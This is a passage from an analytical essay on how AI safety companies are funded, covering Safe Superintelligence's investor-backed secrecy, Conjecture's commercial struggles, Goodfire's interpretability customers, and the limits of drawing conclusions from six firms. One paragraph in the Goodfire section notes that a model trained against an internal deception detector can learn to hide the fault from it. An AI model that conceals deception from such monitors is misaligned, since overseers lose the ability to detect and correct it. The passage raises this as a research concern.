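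### Safe Superintelligence, with nothing to sell

Sutskever, the scientist who "nearly brought down" Altman (Hetzner, 2024), took almost the opposite approach after leaving OpenAI. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In *Superintelligence is within reach*, SSI promises to make only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to use a business model that protects both safety and progress from "short-term commercial pressures".

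Investors valued SSI in the billions before it had any revenue. According to CTech, it had 10 employees when it raised its first $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. By February 2025 it still had no revenue but was negotiating a valuation of more than $30 billion, and the investment firm Greenoaks planned to invest $500 million, Fortune (2025) reported. That round raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

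In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a further investment in SSI but didn't disclose the amount. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) estimates it at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at about $8 billion. Globes also gives $5 billion for NVIDIA's investment, but puts the total at $7 billion. The higher total is more likely, because Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI had already raised $3 billion.

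SSI's $8 billion comes to about $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees, but it would have covered only about ten weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever argued in an interview that such comparisons mislead, because other developers use much of their computing power to serve customers and many of their researchers to build product features. If a rival spends $10 billion a year on computing, uses $6 billion of it for customers and spends half of the rest improving existing products, it has $2 billion left for new ideas. SSI could match that amount for a few years.

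Patel objected that, by outside estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI had to divide its money among more projects, and that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. Eight months later, SSI accepted an investment from Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. The company wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Doing without customers seems to have only postponed SSI's need for very large sums.

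Nvidia's investment also gave SSI a backer that sells chips. According to Globes, SSI will probably repay Nvidia by buying them, so Nvidia could profit from SSI's growth even if SSI never earned anything. Nvidia invested after getting what it called "rare access" to SSI's research. Outsiders can't judge that research, because SSI had released no model, product or paper by late November. SSI plans to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but outsiders can't check whether it is, whereas METR could at least criticize Anthropic's risk reports.

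SSI is a poor test of whether patient investment protects safety, because it is so secretive. No customer can have pressured it to cut corners, but there is no public evidence of how careful it is.

There are hints of pressure on SSI. Meta reportedly tried to buy it in 2025, and when SSI refused, Meta hired Gross, then SSI's chief executive. The Decoder reported that Sutskever took over and told staff and investors that SSI would stay independent. In August 2026 Globes wrote, without naming a source, that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. The same article repeated one investor's prediction that SSI would release a model within days, which didn't happen. If investors did press him, the pressure has had little visible effect. FutureSearch (2026) thinks SSI's cash protects it from such demands, and gave it only a 5% chance of releasing or announcing anything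 before 2027.

Sutskever seems less sure that silence is best than SSI's founding statement implies. He told Patel that selling products forces a developer into a "rat race" with difficult trade-offs, and that it was nice to avoid them. But he also thought people would take powerful AI seriously only after seeing it. Patel added that aircraft and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, found faults and fixed them. Sutskever answered that SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually, and said he had come to value early, incremental deployment more. OpenAI gave a similar safety reason for its first product in 2020.

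He also said SSI might change its plan if superintelligence took a long time to build. Money is presumably at least part of the reason. If SSI spent $3 billion a year, $8 billion would last less than three years, and it would then have to raise more from investors or find something to sell.

### Conjecture, with too little to sell

Conjecture tried a strategy similar to Anthropic's with about a thousandth of SSI's money. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in late 2021 to do alignment research, and hoped that products built on language models would eventually pay for the research. By mid-2023 the company had raised about $10 million from venture capitalists and individual investors, including Gross, who later co-founded SSI.

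Conjecture's first notable product was Verbalize, which turned speech into text. This was a difficult market for a small company, because OpenAI had released Whisper, a strong transcription model that anyone could use for free, in September 2022. Thirty employees at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, so Conjecture would need 18,750 subscribers at $20 a month to cover salaries alone, before any spending on computers.

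Conjecture's later software was closer to its safety ideas. Leahy wanted to replace large, opaque AI systems with ones that solve problems in steps people can follow. A company using such software to check invoices might have one step read the amount, another find the matching order and a third compare them. If the result was wrong, an employee could see which step had failed. Customers have reason to pay for that, and it might also make more capable systems easier to control. Of all the products in these histories, this software came closest to having a safety idea as its main selling point.

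Conjecture never published figures showing that its products could support a large research team. Leahy ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, Conjecture's former head of policy, started ControlAI in 2023. The founders remained concerned about AI, but advocacy suited that concern better than a software business did.

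Conjecture had little money, competed with free software and had no frontier model. Companies with those problems usually struggle whatever they believe about AI, so Conjecture's lack of commercial success doesn't show that the market fails to reward safety. In 2023, some critics worried that it had no clear plan for balancing its investors' interests with its mission, but it never became successful enough for anyone to find out whether they were right.

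### Goodfire, where customers pay to see inside

A company that sells safety work directly might offer a clearer test of demand for it. Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in 2024, specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Its tools can help a developer find which internal patterns go with a behavior, then monitor or change them. Anthropic has long treated such research as important for detecting dangerous intentions that don't show in a model's answers.

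Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Menlo Ventures, which has also invested in Anthropic, led the first round, and Anthropic took part in it. Their investment shows that people already committed to a safety-focused developer believe in interpretability, but not that ordinary companies want to buy it.

Most of Goodfire's customers and partners have worked with it mainly for purposes other than finding out whether an AI model might cause a catastrophe. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten used its methods to protect users' privacy by detecting personal information in messages to an AI assistant. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology laboratory, worked with Goodfire to find out what a model trained on DNA had learned.

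So the demand seems to be mostly for debugging, privacy and discovery. A tool that can find why a model invents a medical fact may also help find why it deceives its operators, so this isn't a criticism of Goodfire. Ordinary customers could pay to improve methods that researchers who study catastrophic risks need. But as the economic models predict, they will pay most for the parts that help with everyday faults. A bank would pay to find out why its model misreads dates in loan contracts. If the same model could help someone design a pathogen, the bank could just block questions about biology and leave the model's knowledge intact.

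Debugging can sometimes interfere with safety. Goodfire has used signals from inside a model to train it to make fewer false statements. But a model trained to avoid setting off a detector can learn to hide the fault from the detector instead of correcting it. A customer who sees errors fall by half will be pleased either way, but a researcher looking for hidden deception may have lost a way to find it. Running the detector on a separate copy of the model that doesn't change during training makes this less likely, though it may not rule it out.

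Companies that sell protection for AI systems show a similar pattern. In 2024 and 2025, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera. These established technology and security companies serve customers who want to stop attackers from stealing data or taking over their software, and some of that protection would also help against catastrophic misuse. The most natural customers for tests of catastrophic risk are governments and frontier developers, and the developers already do much of this testing themselves.

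### Six companies are not an experiment

Even a perfect match between funding and weakened safety promises would prove little across so few developers. Suppose three of the six developers, counting Anthropic, weakened their promises for reasons unrelated to funding. There would be a 1 in 20 chance that they were the three with the most impatient investors. The actual pattern is much less clear, since DeepMind's purpose came under strain without outside investors and there is no way to check whether SSI's did.

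The companies also influenced one another. OpenAI's founders were reacting partly to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever had all worked at OpenAI, and each tried to avoid what they disliked there. Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's example when it designed its trust, while OpenAI had no similar company to learn from in 2019. If Anthropic's structure holds up better, that may be because its founders learned from an earlier mistake, and it may have little to do with their customers.

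Failures are harder to study than successes. Anthropic had to publish hundreds of pages about its finances because it sold shares to the public, while Conjecture left little to examine. Other small companies may have hoped to pay for safety research by selling software, then closed before many people noticed them. Leaving them out makes selling to businesses look like a safer strategy than it is.

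Anthropic and Conjecture also differed in talent and timing. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, one of the first models good enough to sell widely. Tallinn led its first large round, $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried led its second, $580 million in 2022. Both men gave money to reduce the dangers of AI, so Anthropic had sympathetic investors before it had significant sales. Conjecture's founders began a few months later with far less money and no comparable model, so its failure to match Anthropic isn't surprising.

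Favorable terms can also result from success. OpenAI negotiated lower profit caps after showing what GPT-3 could do, and Sutskever could refuse to promise a product because investors knew what he had already built. If only the most promising companies can demand protection for their mission, protected companies will tend to do well even if the protection contributes nothing.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its founders and original purpose stay the same. OpenAI provides the clearest example. In 2024 and early 2025, its investors made billions of dollars conditional on a new structure, and OpenAI adopted one in October 2025. Taylor connected the new structure to raising capital. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept it after two state attorneys general got involved, and no customer is known to have asked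 for that outcome.
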